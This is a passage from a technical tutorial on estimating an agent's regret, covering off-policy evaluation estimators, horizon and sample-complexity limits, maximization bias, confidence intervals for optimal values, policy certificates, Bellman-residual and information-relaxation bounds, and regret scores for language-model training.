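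The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors. With $\hat q$ for the predicted return after an action, $\hat v$ for the prediction before the action, and $w_t$ for the weight up to step $t$, each episode contributes

$$\sum_t \Big[ w_t\,\big(r_t - \hat q(s_t,a_t)\big) + w_{t-1}\,\hat v(s_t)\Big],$$

where the weight before the first step is 1. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, show why the name fits: the estimate converges to the true value if either the model or the weights are right.

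A single fork illustrates this. The recorded mouse turned left half the time, turning left succeeds 70% of the time, and the target policy always turns left, so the policy's value is 0.7. A wrong model predicts 0.5. Wrong weights are calculated as if the mouse turned left only 40% of the time, so each left turn gets a weight of 2.5 instead of 2. The table shows the average estimates.

| Model | Weights | Direct | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
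|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.70 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.75 |

When the model and the weights are both wrong, the doubly robust estimator's error is the product of their errors. Here the model is off by 0.2 and the weights by 25%, so the estimate is off by 0.05. The estimator also reduces variance. With 100 episodes and correct weights, its standard error is 0.065 if the model is right, compared with 0.095 for importance sampling.

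The doubly robust estimator still has weights of a million, though. Over 20 coin flips, almost no episode matches the target policy beyond the first dozen steps, so the estimate for later steps has no corrections and depends entirely on the model.

### When the horizon makes the cost exponential

Kallus and Uehara calculate the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples, which shows whether a better estimator could avoid this problem. This minimum depends on what we assume about the environment.

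If the next state and reward may depend on the whole history, the lowest variance any estimator can achieve without further assumptions grows exponentially with the number of steps, provided that the two policies keep differing and the outcomes stay partly random. Knowing exactly how the recorded agent chose its actions does not lower this minimum.

The variance can be lower if the environment is *Markov*, meaning that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. An estimator can then replace the weight for a whole history with a ratio for a single step. This ratio is how often the target policy would be in this state and take this action at this step, divided by how often the recorded agent did. If the ratio never exceeds some constant, the lowest achievable variance grows at most with the square of the number of steps.

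To put numbers on this, imagine 20 rooms in a row with two levers in each. Either lever opens the door to the next room, and each pays 0.05 half the time. Every policy is therefore worth 0.5. The recorded mouse pulled levers at random for 10,000 episodes, so about 5,000 episodes contain any given lever, and the ratio for a single moment is always 2. The standard error for one fixed policy is:

| Method | Standard error |
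|---|---|
| Importance sampling on whole episodes | 5.2 |
| Best possible without the Markov assumption | 0.36 |
| Best possible with it | 0.0016 |

The last estimator adds up the average payments of the 20 levers, which it can do even though no recorded episode pulled exactly those 20.

If the wrong lever in each room instead drops the mouse through a trapdoor and ends the episode, the environment is still Markov, but only one random episode in a million gets past all 20 levers. In 10,000 episodes, the mouse seldom gets much beyond the fourteenth room, so there is no data on the rest. The ratio for the last room is again about a million. The Markov assumption helps when different routes lead back to the same states, but it helps little when only a long run of correct choices reaches the states that matter, as is often the case in hard levels.

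Treating the whole history as the state does not make an environment Markov in a useful way. Kallus and Uehara point out that every history is then its own state, so the ratio for a single moment is again the original product of weights.

In tasks that go on forever, discounting can keep the estimate accurate if it shrinks future rewards faster than the weights grow. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, find that accurate estimation is possible when the two policies are similar enough relative to the discount factor, and that past this sharp threshold it is impossible in some environments. If the data come from choosing between two actions by coin flip and the environment is not assumed to be Markov, their formula requires a discount factor below about 0.71. The maze and robot experiments used 0.995 and 0.99. If the environment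 is Markov and its rules stay the same over time, the limit on the error depends on the total number of recorded steps instead of the number of episodes. One very long episode can then be enough, as long as it keeps moving through all the states that the target policy would visit.

In short tasks, the refinements don't always reduce variance. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2020) gives examples with only two steps. In one of them, the variance is 0.23 when weighting whole episodes, 0.27 for the per-decision version, and 0.32 for the version with a ratio for each single moment. Each refinement makes the individual weights less variable, but it also changes how the weighted rewards of different steps vary together, and those covariances can add more variance than the refinement removes. Over long horizons,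 each refinement usually does lower the variance. The variance of weighting whole episodes then grows exponentially with the number of steps, while under suitable conditions the variance of the other two can grow no faster than the square of that number.

### Broad data may still not be enough

The lever rooms have few states, so the data can contain each one many times. In a large environment, most states never occur twice, so an estimator has to generalize from features, such as the distance to the nearest wall. Good features and data that vary in every feature are sufficient for ordinary prediction, but they may not be sufficient for estimating the best obtainable value.

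*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves that estimating a policy's value can take an impractical amount of data, even if every policy's value is exactly a weighted sum of $d$ known features and the data cover all the features as evenly as possible. Under these assumptions the problem is easy for a single step, but in some environments with $H$ steps, any method needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples for a reasonably accurate estimate. With 10 features, that is about ten million samples for 10 steps and about 10¹⁴ for 20 steps.

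Errors grow as they pass backward through the episode, because the estimate for each step relies on the estimate for the next one, often for feature combinations outside the range of the data. If each step doubled the error, an error of one millionth at the end of the episode would grow to about 1 going back 20 steps.

Wang and colleagues use a simple construction to extend this to finding a good policy, and the same construction applies to regret. At the start, the agent can take a fixed reward of 0.5 and stop, or enter one of the hard environments. Telling whether an agent that takes the 0.5 falls short requires knowing how much the best policy would earn in that environment.

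Their data cover the features but not necessarily every state. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore assume much stronger coverage, under which no policy makes any state and action more than 16 times as likely as they are in the data. They also give the learner two candidate value functions, one of them guaranteed to be right. Even so, in some environments any method needs a number of samples proportional to at least the cube root of the number of states to choose between the two. With 10¹⁸ states, a modest number for camera images, that means millions of samples.

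Their construction relies on *over-coverage*, meaning that the data include states that no policy can reach. These states create misleading correlations with the states that matter. Foster and colleagues have a second theorem for data that come from real behavior and so contain no such states. The required number of samples is then either still polynomial in the number of states or exponential in the coverage constant or in the effective length of the task.

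These theorems concern only the worst environments. The bound is no obstacle in a maze with 676 combinations of position and direction, because the cube root of 676 is only about 9. Stronger assumptions also avoid the problem. The usual one is that the function class is *complete*, meaning that whenever it contains an estimate of the future, it also contains the estimate that follows from it for one step earlier. But adding a single function to a class can destroy this property, and nobody can confirm from the data that it holds for a large neural network. A network's estimate for a long task may therefore be far off even when its fit to the recorded steps looks excellent.

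### The highest of many noisy estimates

Even if the estimate for each candidate policy is unbiased, taking the highest estimate creates a false gap, as does picking a comparator because it did well. The gap grows with the number of candidates. For ten equally good policies whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 0.1, the gap averages about 0.15. It averages about 0.25 with 100 policies and 0.32 with 1,000.

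Searching over policies for the highest importance sampling estimate gives absurd results. In the 20-step task with 10,000 coin-flip episodes, a policy that repeats the actions of any episode with a return of 1 has an estimated value of at least 105. The search will always pick such a policy, although no policy can earn more than 1. Self-normalized importance sampling avoids this by averaging the returns of the episodes that match the policy's actions, but there is nearly always only one such episode. Its maximum is then the best return seen, which is also the figure MaxMC uses, and lucky wins can inflate it in the same way.

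In *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013), van Hasselt calls the highest sample average the maximum estimator and proves that it never errs downward on average. Its bias is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{M-1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_i)}$$

for $M$ estimates $\hat\mu_i$. For the ten policies this comes to 0.3, about twice the actual bias, because the bound has to hold for every distribution and not only for normal errors.

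In common cases, no correction can remove the bias completely. Statisticians proved this for two normal distributions in 1968, and later for any number of them and for many other families of distributions. The case of two policies, one worth 0 and the other worth $a$, shows why. The higher value is 0 when $a$ is negative and $a$ when $a$ is positive, so its graph has a corner at 0. When the noise is normally distributed, the average result of any estimator changes smoothly with $a$. A smooth curve cannot match the cornered graph everywhere, so the estimator must be biased for some values of $a$.

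The alternative is to choose the best policy on one half of the data and evaluate it on the other, as with the comparators. Swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates gives two-fold cross-validation. Van Hasselt proves that, on average, this does not overestimate the maximum. It can underestimate it, because the chosen policy may not be the best one and may have a lower value. The table gives the bias for two policies when each policy's estimate from the full data has a standard error of 0.1.

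| True difference between the policies | Maximum estimator | Two-fold cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.056 | 0 |
| 0.1 | +0.020 | −0.031 |
| 0.3 | +0.001 | −0.020 |

Cross-validation is unbiased when the policies are equally good, which is the worst case for the maximum estimator. When the policies differ a little, cross-validation can be the more biased of the two. Van Hasselt cites a test of a classifier that could do no better than guess, so its true error rate was 50%. Picking the best settings on the same data gave an estimate of 41.7%, and nested cross-validation gave 54.2%.

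Other estimators fall in between. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (Waltz and Okhrin, 2022) describes one that averages all the estimates, weighting each by the probability that it is the highest. Its bias always lies between those of the other two methods and can be positive or negative, depending on the case. The paper also proposes a new estimator, which averages all the estimates that are not significantly lower than the highest one. A stricter significance level keeps more policies in the average, which lowers the result. At a level of 0.5, the method is the same as the maximum estimator.

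When estimating regret, the choice between the maximum estimator and cross-validation depends on which mistake is worse. The maximum estimator falsely reports gaps for agents that are already as good as possible. Cross-validation can miss a real gap, but a large gap that remains after cross-validation is hard to explain by selection alone. This holds only if the underlying estimates are sound, because splitting the data does not correct a biased model or provide information about a corridor that the recorded agent never entered.

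### Learning the best value before the best policy

In some one-step problems, one can estimate the best value without finding the best policy, because the value depends on much less information than the policy does.

Suppose each patient has $d$ measurements, scaled to be independent standard normal variables. For a patient with measurements $x$, one treatment has an expected benefit of $\beta\cdot x$, where $\beta$ is an unknown list of $d$ weights, and a second treatment has the opposite effect, $-\beta\cdot x$. The best policy gives each patient whichever treatment has the positive expected benefit. Following this policy requires knowing the direction of $\beta$, but its average benefit is about 0.80 times the length of $\beta$ whatever the direction.

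The length of $\beta$ is easier to estimate. *Sublinear Optimal Policy Value Estimation in Contextual Bandits* does this by comparing pairs of patients. If two patients have measurements $x_i$ and $x_j$ and outcomes $y_i$ and $y_j$ under the first treatment, the product $y_i\,y_j\,(x_i\cdot x_j)$ equals the squared length of $\beta$ on average. Each product is very noisy, but 1,000 patients form almost 500,000 pairs to average over. For $K$ treatments, the paper's method estimates the average benefit of each treatment and how the benefits of every pair vary together, then computes the expected maximum. It needs roughly $K\sqrt d/\varepsilon^2$ samples, up to a constant factor, for an error of $\varepsilon$, while learning a good policy requires a number proportional to $d$. With 10,000 measurements per patient, the difference is a factor of about 100. The paper also proves that no method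 can do much better, even if it chooses treatments adaptively. In tests on real data about joke recommendations and doses for inhibiting cancer cells, the method's estimates quickly got close to the best value.

This calculation works because a normal distribution has a simple form. It also assumes we know how the measurements vary and correlate, for example from a large database of patient records that don't include outcomes. Without that knowledge, the advantage shrinks, and the required number of samples becomes nearly proportional to $d$ as the desired error gets smaller.

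Lee and colleagues drop the assumption of a normal distribution and replace the maximum with a polynomial, whose average they can estimate from products over small groups of patients. The number of samples needed still grows only with $\sqrt d$, but it grows exponentially as the allowed error shrinks, so the result is mostly theoretical. Their more practical method instead estimates an upper bound on the best value, using a number of samples proportional to $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^2$. The bound is tight for normally distributed features. An upper bound on the best value also gives an upper bound on the regret, which policy certificates provide by other means.

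They also show that estimating the best value sometimes takes about as much data as finding the best behavior. With $K$ levers whose payments are unrelated, any method needs, in the worst case, a number of pulls proportional to $K/\varepsilon^2$ to estimate the best average payment to within $\varepsilon$, about as many as it takes to find the best lever. If 999 of 1,000 levers pay 0.5 on average and the last may pay 0.6, you can't find the best value without trying that one. The same problem arises with features when the data hardly vary in some directions.

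All of this concerns single decisions, with data that contain every treatment in equal numbers.

### Confidence intervals for the best value

Someone who reports a regret of 0.1 should also report how uncertain that estimate is. Standard methods give a valid confidence interval for the value of a fixed policy, but they can fail badly for the best obtainable value when several actions are equally good.

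The 20 lever rooms are such a case, because all the levers pay the same on average. One way to estimate the best value is to choose the lever with the higher recorded average payment in each room, add up these averages, and put the usual 95% interval around the total. Each room adds a small upward bias, so the total bias grows in proportion to the number of rooms, while the random error grows only with its square root. Over 20 rooms, the bias is about 2.5 standard errors, and the interval contains the true value only about 25% of the time. Recording more episodes does not raise this percentage, because the bias and the width of the interval shrink at the same rate.

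Whitehouse, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing*, deal with ties in one-step and two-step decisions. They stress that ties are realistic, since many medicines do nothing for many patients. Their method replaces the maximum of the action values $u_1,\dots,u_N$ with a smooth average that favors the high ones:

$$\frac{\sum_i u_i\,e^{\beta u_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta u_j}}.$$

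Here $\beta$ controls how strongly the average favors the highest value. If two actions are both worth 0.7, the average is exactly 0.7. If they are worth 0.7 and 0.6, it is 0.673 with $\beta = 10$ and 0.699 with $\beta = 50$. Another common smoothing function is too high by $\ln 2/\beta$ when two actions tie, or 0.07 with $\beta = 10$, and this error makes the interval invalid. The softmax average is least accurate for near ties, so Whitehouse and colleagues have to assume that near ties are not too common. Their method then gives valid intervals with a fixed number of fitted models, whereas earlier methods that allowed for ties needed more models as the data grew.

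They suggest using the method to estimate the gap between the best value and an existing policy's value. This gap is the policy's regret, averaged over the population, relative to the best policy that sees the same information. An average is less useful for flagging problems. If 1% of patients lose a full point and the rest lose nothing, the average regret is 0.01, which is too small to distinguish from zero with an interval of ±0.03.

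Tasks with many steps are harder because a tie at one step affects the estimates of future value at every earlier step. According to Wei's *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025), smoothing the choice of action after estimating the best action values does not generally remove the problem. The paper studies a smoothed estimate that works under further conditions, and applies its methods to Drink Less, a trial of notifications from a mobile health app.

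*Optimal Value Inference for Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds the smoothing into the calculation of the action values, so that the estimated future is always consistent with the smoothed policy. The method estimates the best long-run average reward per step. The bias from smoothing shrinks exponentially as $\beta$ grows, so over a wide range of $\beta$ the bias is negligible and the estimate is still stable. In a simulation with 100 states, 100 actions and five equally good actions in every state, the method's intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. A standard method, which first picks the apparently best policy and then evaluates it, gave intervals that missed the true value too often, even with long records.

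The guarantee depends on two assumptions that rule out the mazes with the hidden corridor. The data must contain every action in every state, and every policy must eventually lead from any state to any other. A mouse that walks up and down the hall forever violates both, because it never reaches the rest of the maze and its record therefore lacks the actions available there.

Lu and colleagues also tried the method on records of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, using software tools to complete 37 tasks. The records cover 296 attempts and 1,047 steps, and the reward for each step is the progress it makes on the task. Each state includes only the type of task, whether progress is none, partial or complete, and whether the agent has already used a tool. For tasks that need a single step, the estimates stayed close to the reference value of 0.98. For longer tasks, with a reference value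 of 0.44, the estimates were much less certain but still of the right magnitude, while the standard method sometimes produced action values in the tens of thousands. The comparison shows that the new method is more stable, but it is a weaker test of accuracy because the reference values come from the same 1,047 steps. The 30 states and 36 actions form 1,080 combinations, more than the number of steps, so the records cannot contain them all, and the reference values cannot reflect a useful tool call that GPT-4o never tried.

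## Bounding the shortfall from above

To decide whether an agent is good enough, we need an upper limit on its regret. A comparator gives only a lower limit, which can show that an agent is bad but never that it is good enough. To show that an agent loses at most 0.1 per episode, we have to show that no policy, including those nobody has tried, earns over 0.1 more per episode than the agent.

We can measure the agent's value by running it, so an upper bound on the best obtainable value gives an upper bound on the regret. The rules of the task sometimes provide a bound on the best value. For example, a mouse that finds the cheese in 97% of episodes has a regret of at most 0.03, because no return exceeds 1. The resulting bound on regret can be loose. In the timed mazes, an agent that always takes the shortest path of 20 steps gets a return of 0.928 and has no regret, but the bound is 0.072.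 For a mouse that never finds the cheese, the bound is 1, which is uninformative.

A safety check should overestimate the shortfall rather than underestimate it. In the mazes with the hidden corridor, PVL, MaxMC and MNA all fell to 0, but a valid upper bound based only on the mouse's record cannot be below 1.

### Policy certificates

*Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposes learning algorithms that output, before each episode, a measure of how far the current policy may fall short. This *policy certificate* is an optimistic estimate of the best obtainable value minus a pessimistic estimate of the current policy's value.

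For example, suppose a mouse chooses one of two doors, then pulls one of the two levers in the room behind it. Each lever gives a reward of 1 with some unknown probability and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results so far, with a range for each lever's average reward. The ranges come from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, with a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(160)/(2n)}$ after $n$ pulls. If the number of pulls of each lever was fixed in advance, there is at least a 95% probability that all four ranges contain the true averages.

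| Lever | Pulls | Average payment | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, left room | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| B, left room | 400 | 0.50 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| C, right room | 100 | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.56 |
| D, right room | 25 | 0.36 | 0.04 to 0.68 |

The calculation runs backward from the end of the episode:

1. The optimistic value of each room is the highest upper end among its levers, which is 0.75 on the left and 0.68 on the right.
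2. The optimistic value at the start is the higher of the two, 0.75. If the ranges hold, no policy is worth more.
3. The mouse follows the optimistic estimates, so it goes left and pulls lever A.
4. The pessimistic value of this policy is the lower end for lever A, 0.65.
5. The certificate is 0.75 − 0.65 = 0.10, so the mouse's regret is at most 0.10.

If nobody had ever pulled lever D, its range would be 0 to 1, and the mouse would go right to try it, with a certificate of 1. The same estimates also bound the regret of a mouse that doesn't follow them. A mouse that always pulls lever A would have a regret of at most 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. To bring this bound much below 0.30, it would have to try lever D, because more pulls of A would not be enough.

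ORLC, the algorithm of Dann and colleagues, does the same over many steps, and it also has to learn where each action leads. For action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, it computes

$$\tilde Q_h(s,a)=\hat r+\hat P\,\tilde V_{h+1}+\psi, \qquad \underline{Q}_h(s,a)=\hat r+\hat P\,\underline V_{h+1}-\psi.$$

Here $\hat r$ is the average recorded reward, $\hat P$ averages over the recorded next states, $\tilde V$ and $\underline V$ are the optimistic and pessimistic values of those states, and $\psi$ is a margin that shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. The algorithm clips both estimates to the range of possible returns. The margin depends partly on the gap between $\tilde V$ and $\underline V$ at the next step, so computing the pessimistic estimate also sharpens the optimistic one. As a result, ORLC has a better guarantee on its learning speed than earlier algorithms.

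### What the certificates guarantee

With a chosen probability, such as 95%, every certificate that the algorithm ever issues is valid. That alone would be worth little, because a certificate equal to the highest possible return is always valid. Dann and colleagues therefore also limit how often a certificate can exceed a given size $\varepsilon$. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, this happens in at most about

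$$\frac{SAH^2}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{S^2AH^3}{\varepsilon}$$

episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. In the worst case, no algorithm can do much better than the first term.

These numbers grow quickly. For a 13 by 13 maze with 676 combinations of position and direction, three possible moves, a limit of 250 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first term is about 10¹⁰ and the second is about 2 × 10¹⁴. The formula allows a reward of 1 on every step, so its results are probably too high for a maze that gives a reward only once. The guarantee also assumes that the agent can recognize every state and visit it often enough to count the outcomes, so it does not cover agents that work from camera images.

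Dann and colleagues tested a version for tasks whose rewards depend on an observed context, such as a patient's background. The simulated task had 10 states, 40 actions and five steps. Halfway through 4 million episodes, previously rare contexts became common, and both the agent's regret and the certificates jumped. The correlation between the certificates and the true regret was 0.94.

In a simpler test with one decision per episode, the correlation was 0.88. When a certificate exceeded 0.2, the policy was more than 0.2 short of the best in just over 42% of cases. An alarm at that level would therefore be false more often than not, but as long as the certificates are valid, it would never miss a policy more than 0.2 short.

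A certificate concerns expected return, so an agent with a small certificate can still have rare large losses. Steier recommends deploying an agent only when its certificate is below the tolerance. This rule makes sense only if the tolerance also applies to an average.

More recent work has sharpened the theory but not extended it to large environments. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that must learn a good policy for each of $M$ known reward functions in the same environment. Their algorithm compares optimistic estimates with conservative ones from fresh episodes, and practices more on the reward functions where the gap is large. It needs about $SAH^3\log M/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, again ignoring other logarithmic factors. Handling 1,000 reward functions instead of one multiplies the number of episodes by roughly 7, rather than 1,000.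 The bound has an extra factor of $H$ compared with the first term for ORLC because Chen and Zhang let the rules of the environment differ from step to step.

### The largest Bellman residual

When an environment has too many states to count, we can start from any estimate $U$ of the best obtainable value, such as the output of a neural network, and check whether it is consistent from one step to the next. The *Bellman optimality residual* of a state is the amount by which looking one step ahead improves on the estimate:

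$$\rho(s)=\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma U(s')\big]-U(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. If no residual in any state exceeds $\varepsilon$, then the best obtainable value satisfies

$$V^*(s)\le U(s)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

This follows from raising the estimate by $c=\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. Looking one step ahead then gives at most $U(s)+\varepsilon+\gamma c$, which equals the raised estimate $U(s)+c$. So whatever the agent does, its next reward plus the discounted raised estimate for the next state is on average no higher than the raised estimate for the current state. Adding this up over the episode shows that the agent's expected return cannot exceed the raised estimate at the start. *Weakly Coupled Dynamic Program* (2014) calls an estimate with this property a *supersolution* and treats the bound as a standard result.

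The bound can be too loose to be useful because it divides the residual by $1-\gamma$. With a discount factor of 0.99, a residual of 0.01 adds 1 to the bound, which makes it useless if returns lie between 0 and 1. The residual would have to stay below 0.0005 in every state to add less than 0.05. If episodes last at most 20 steps, a residual of 0.01 adds only 0.18, but at 250 steps it already adds 0.92.

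A better proof would not remove this factor. Suppose a lever pays 0.01 at every step forever, and $U$ is 0. The residual is 0.01 and the true value is 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, which equals the bound.

The bound also requires the *largest* residual over all states and actions. In the maze with the hidden cheese, an estimate of 0 everywhere has a residual of 0 at every recorded step. The step that reaches the cheese has a residual of 1, but the mouse never takes it. Therefore, neither the average nor the largest residual in the record gives an upper bound.

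*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) examines how well the average Bellman error reflects the quality of a value estimate. The paper considers a fixed policy, so its Bellman error has no maximum over actions, but the two problems it identifies also affect the optimality residual.

One problem is that errors cancel. With a discount factor of 0.99, an estimate that is too high by 1 in every state has a Bellman error of only 0.01, because both sides of the comparison are too high. An estimate that is off by 1 in a random direction in each state has a value error of the same size, but its average Bellman error is about 1. At this discount factor, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere between 0.5 and 100, even when the average includes every state the policy visits.

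The other problem is missing data. Suppose there are no rewards anywhere, and the record contains a single step from one state to another. Estimating the first state's value as 0.99 and the second's as 1 gives a Bellman error of 0 on this record, although both values should be 0.

Fujimoto and colleagues found both problems when they trained value estimates for simulated robots. On the noisiest data for a humanoid robot, a method that directly minimizes the Bellman error had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, but its values were off by 63% of the average true value. A method that instead fits each estimate to the previous one had a mean squared Bellman error of 484, but its values were off by only 10%.

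Large residuals are more informative than small ones. If the Bellman residual is 1 in some state, the value estimate must be off by at least about 0.5 somewhere. Steier suggests checking whether residuals on new data grow with the length of the task, which would show that the type of function used to estimate value is wrong for the environment. But residuals can support an upper bound on regret only after we check every state.

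### Charging for a look into the future

*Information relaxation* bounds the best obtainable value from above, using the average return of an imaginary planner that knows the outcome of every chance event in advance. Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in *Information relaxations and duality in stochastic dynamic programs*, developed the general method from earlier work on pricing financial options. The bound holds because the planner can ignore what it knows, so it can always do at least as well as a real agent. Without a penalty, the bound is often far too high, and the method lowers it by subtracting a penalty from the planner's return for using its knowledge.

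Consider an agent that guesses the result of a fair coin toss and earns 1 if it is right. No real agent can average more than 0.5. A planner that sees the coin first is right every time, so the free bound is 1. Now charge the planner the difference between what its guess earns and what the same guess would earn on average:

| | Reward | Charge | Reward minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right guess | 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
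| Wrong guess | 0 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.5 |

After a wrong guess, the charge is negative, so it adds 0.5 to the reward. The planner now gets 0.5 whatever it does, so the bound is 0.5, which is the true best value. For a real agent, the charge subtracts 0.5 half of the time and adds 0.5 the other half, so it averages zero.

That last property makes the bound valid. Write $\omega$ for all the chance events of an episode, $a$ for the planner's sequence of actions, $R$ for the return and $z$ for the total charge. If the average total charge to every real policy is 0 or less, then

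$$V^*\le \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a}\big(R(a,\omega)-z(a,\omega)\big)\Big].$$

The best real policy loses nothing to such charges on average, and the planner can always copy it, so the planner's average is at least $V^*$. The size of the charge affects only how tight the bound is. In the coin example, charging either half as much or one and a half times as much gives a bound of 0.75.

In a task with many steps, the charge at each step is the planner's luck on that step. With $\hat V$ as an estimate of the best obtainable value from the next state, and without discounting, it is

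$$z_t = r_t+\hat V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[r_t+\hat V(s_{t+1})\big],$$

where the average is over the chance events of that step. If $\hat V$ is exact, the charge cancels the whole benefit of seeing the future. As *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties* (2019) explains, the planner then has no incentive to depart from the best real policy.

An exact $\hat V$ would make the bound unnecessary, but a rough one can work well because the penalties depend only on differences in $\hat V$ between possible next states. An estimate that is too high by 1 in every state gives exactly the same penalties as the correct one, even though this kind of error can be present when the Bellman error is small. If $\hat V$ is a supersolution, the new bound is never worse than $\hat V$ itself, so information relaxation can tighten a bound that came from Bellman residuals.

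Brown and Smith (2022) show how much the charge can help in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*. In their example, a shop orders goods over five periods without knowing the demand. The aim is to minimize cost, so the method gives a lower bound on cost instead of an upper bound on reward. With highly variable demand, the lowest achievable cost is 607. A planner that knows all future demand pays 248, so the bound without a charge is 41% of the lowest achievable cost. A simple charge, which replaces each period's actual cost with its expected cost, raises the bound to 600, or 99%. With less variable demand, the bound is already 84% without a charge.

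### What the planner needs

The method requires a simulator whose randomness we can fix, so that the planner can compare different actions under the same random draws. In *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning*, El Shar and Jiang (2020) write the next state as a known function of the current state, the action and a separate random number. In the shop, the random number is the demand, which does not depend on the order. Hospital records don't allow this comparison, because they do not show how the same patient would have responded to another treatment.

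The free bound also depends on how the simulator uses its random numbers. Take the lottery that every policy wins with probability 0.1, where MaxMC gave a score of about 0.9. If a single draw decides the outcome whatever the agent does, the planner can't change it either, so the free bound is 0.1 and the regret is correctly estimated as 0. But if the agent chooses among ten tickets with separate draws, the planner picks a winning ticket whenever there is one, and the free bound rises to 0.65. The right charge lowers it back to 0.1.

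Information relaxation removes the difficulty that comes from chance, but the planner must still find the best sequence of actions for each set of random numbers, which can take a long search. If the search misses that sequence, the result may be too low and is no longer a valid bound. In a maze without chance events, there is no future to reveal, so the planner still has to solve the maze.

Revealing only part of the future is sometimes a better compromise. In a second version of the shop, costs and average demand also drift at random. With no penalty for using advance information, a planner that knows everything in advance gives a bound of about 47% of the lowest achievable cost. A planner that knows the drift but not the actual demand gives a bound of about 99%, although each of its problems is harder to solve.

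### Reporting a bracket

An upper bound on regret is most useful alongside a lower bound from a comparator. Suppose an agent succeeds in 62% of episodes and a comparator in 71%, over 1,000 episodes each, and information relaxation puts the best obtainable value at 0.80 or less. The agent's regret is then between 0.09 and 0.18, before allowing for sampling error. With margins of 0.03 for each success rate and 0.01 for the information relaxation bound, the range widens to between 0.03 and 0.22.

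A report should give both ends of the bracket, the method and assumptions behind each, and the probability that both ends hold. If each of the three measurements has a 95% margin, the probability that all three hold is at least 85%. The chance that at least one bracket is wrong grows with the number of levels. Among 10,000 levels with separate 95% brackets, about 500 could be wrong. Making all of them hold at once with 95% probability requires margins about 2.3 times as wide.

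What one may conclude depends on where the tolerance falls. Here are some brackets for a tolerance of 0.1:

| Regret bracket | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0.00 to 0.05 | The agent is good enough |
| 0.15 to 0.40 | The agent is not good enough |
| 0.03 to 0.22 | Undecided |
| 0.00 to 1.00 | Undecided, and nothing is known about the size of the regret |

A wide bracket justifies neither approving the agent nor concluding that it is bad. Its midpoint is not an estimate. A bracket of 0 to 1 has a midpoint of 0.5, which readers could mistake for a finding that the agent is mediocre. When the brackets for two levels overlap, they don't establish which level ranks higher.

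El Shar and Jiang compute both bounds with the same random numbers and the same charges, which ensures that the lower bound never exceeds the upper one. In the coin example, an agent that always guesses heads gets 0.5 after charges on every toss, and so does the planner, so a single toss shows that the regret is 0. Where a gap remains, even a wide one, it can still guide further work. Brown and Smith suggest comparing the planner's decisions with those of the real policy. In one inventory problem, the planner ordered less just before demand fell, while the real policy kept ordering too much. This suggested allowing for a possible fall in demand, and the resulting better policy would raise the lower bound on the best obtainable value.

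For the stocked and the empty maze, we can tell from the mouse's record only that the shortfall is between 0 and 1, so a safety check needs "unknown" as a possible answer besides yes and no.

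## Measuring the shortfall of language models

For a language model, a level is a prompt (the text a person gives the model) or a longer task, such as repairing a program. One response is an episode, and its grade is the return. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one try and fail on the next. The model's value on a prompt is its average grade over many responses.

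When a math problem has a known answer, regret is easier to calculate for a language model than for an agent in a maze. If a correct response earns 1, the best obtainable value is 1, because some possible response contains the answer. A model that succeeds at rate $p$ then has a regret of $1-p$. But nobody knows the best obtainable value for a conjecture that may have no proof, or for a request for advice, where a much better response than any yet written may exist.

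### The best response minus the others

Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, estimate regret from the model's own responses. Their method is called eva, short for Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play, and one round goes like this:

1. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer, scores them.
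2. The program computes a regret score for each prompt.
3. It draws prompts with probabilities proportional to their scores.
4. A language model rewrites these prompts into new, often harder ones, and the first model trains on a mix of new and old prompts.

With $r$ for the reward model's score and $y_+$ for the highest-scoring response, the regret score of a prompt $x$ is

$$\text{info}(x)=\big|\,r(x,y_{\text{baseline}})-r(x,y_+)\,\big|.$$

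The baseline is the average score if the model trains on fresh responses as it goes (online), and the lowest score if it trains on a batch of responses collected beforehand (offline). Suppose six responses score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. Subtracting the baseline from the highest score gives 0.9 − 0.43 = 0.47 online and 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 offline.

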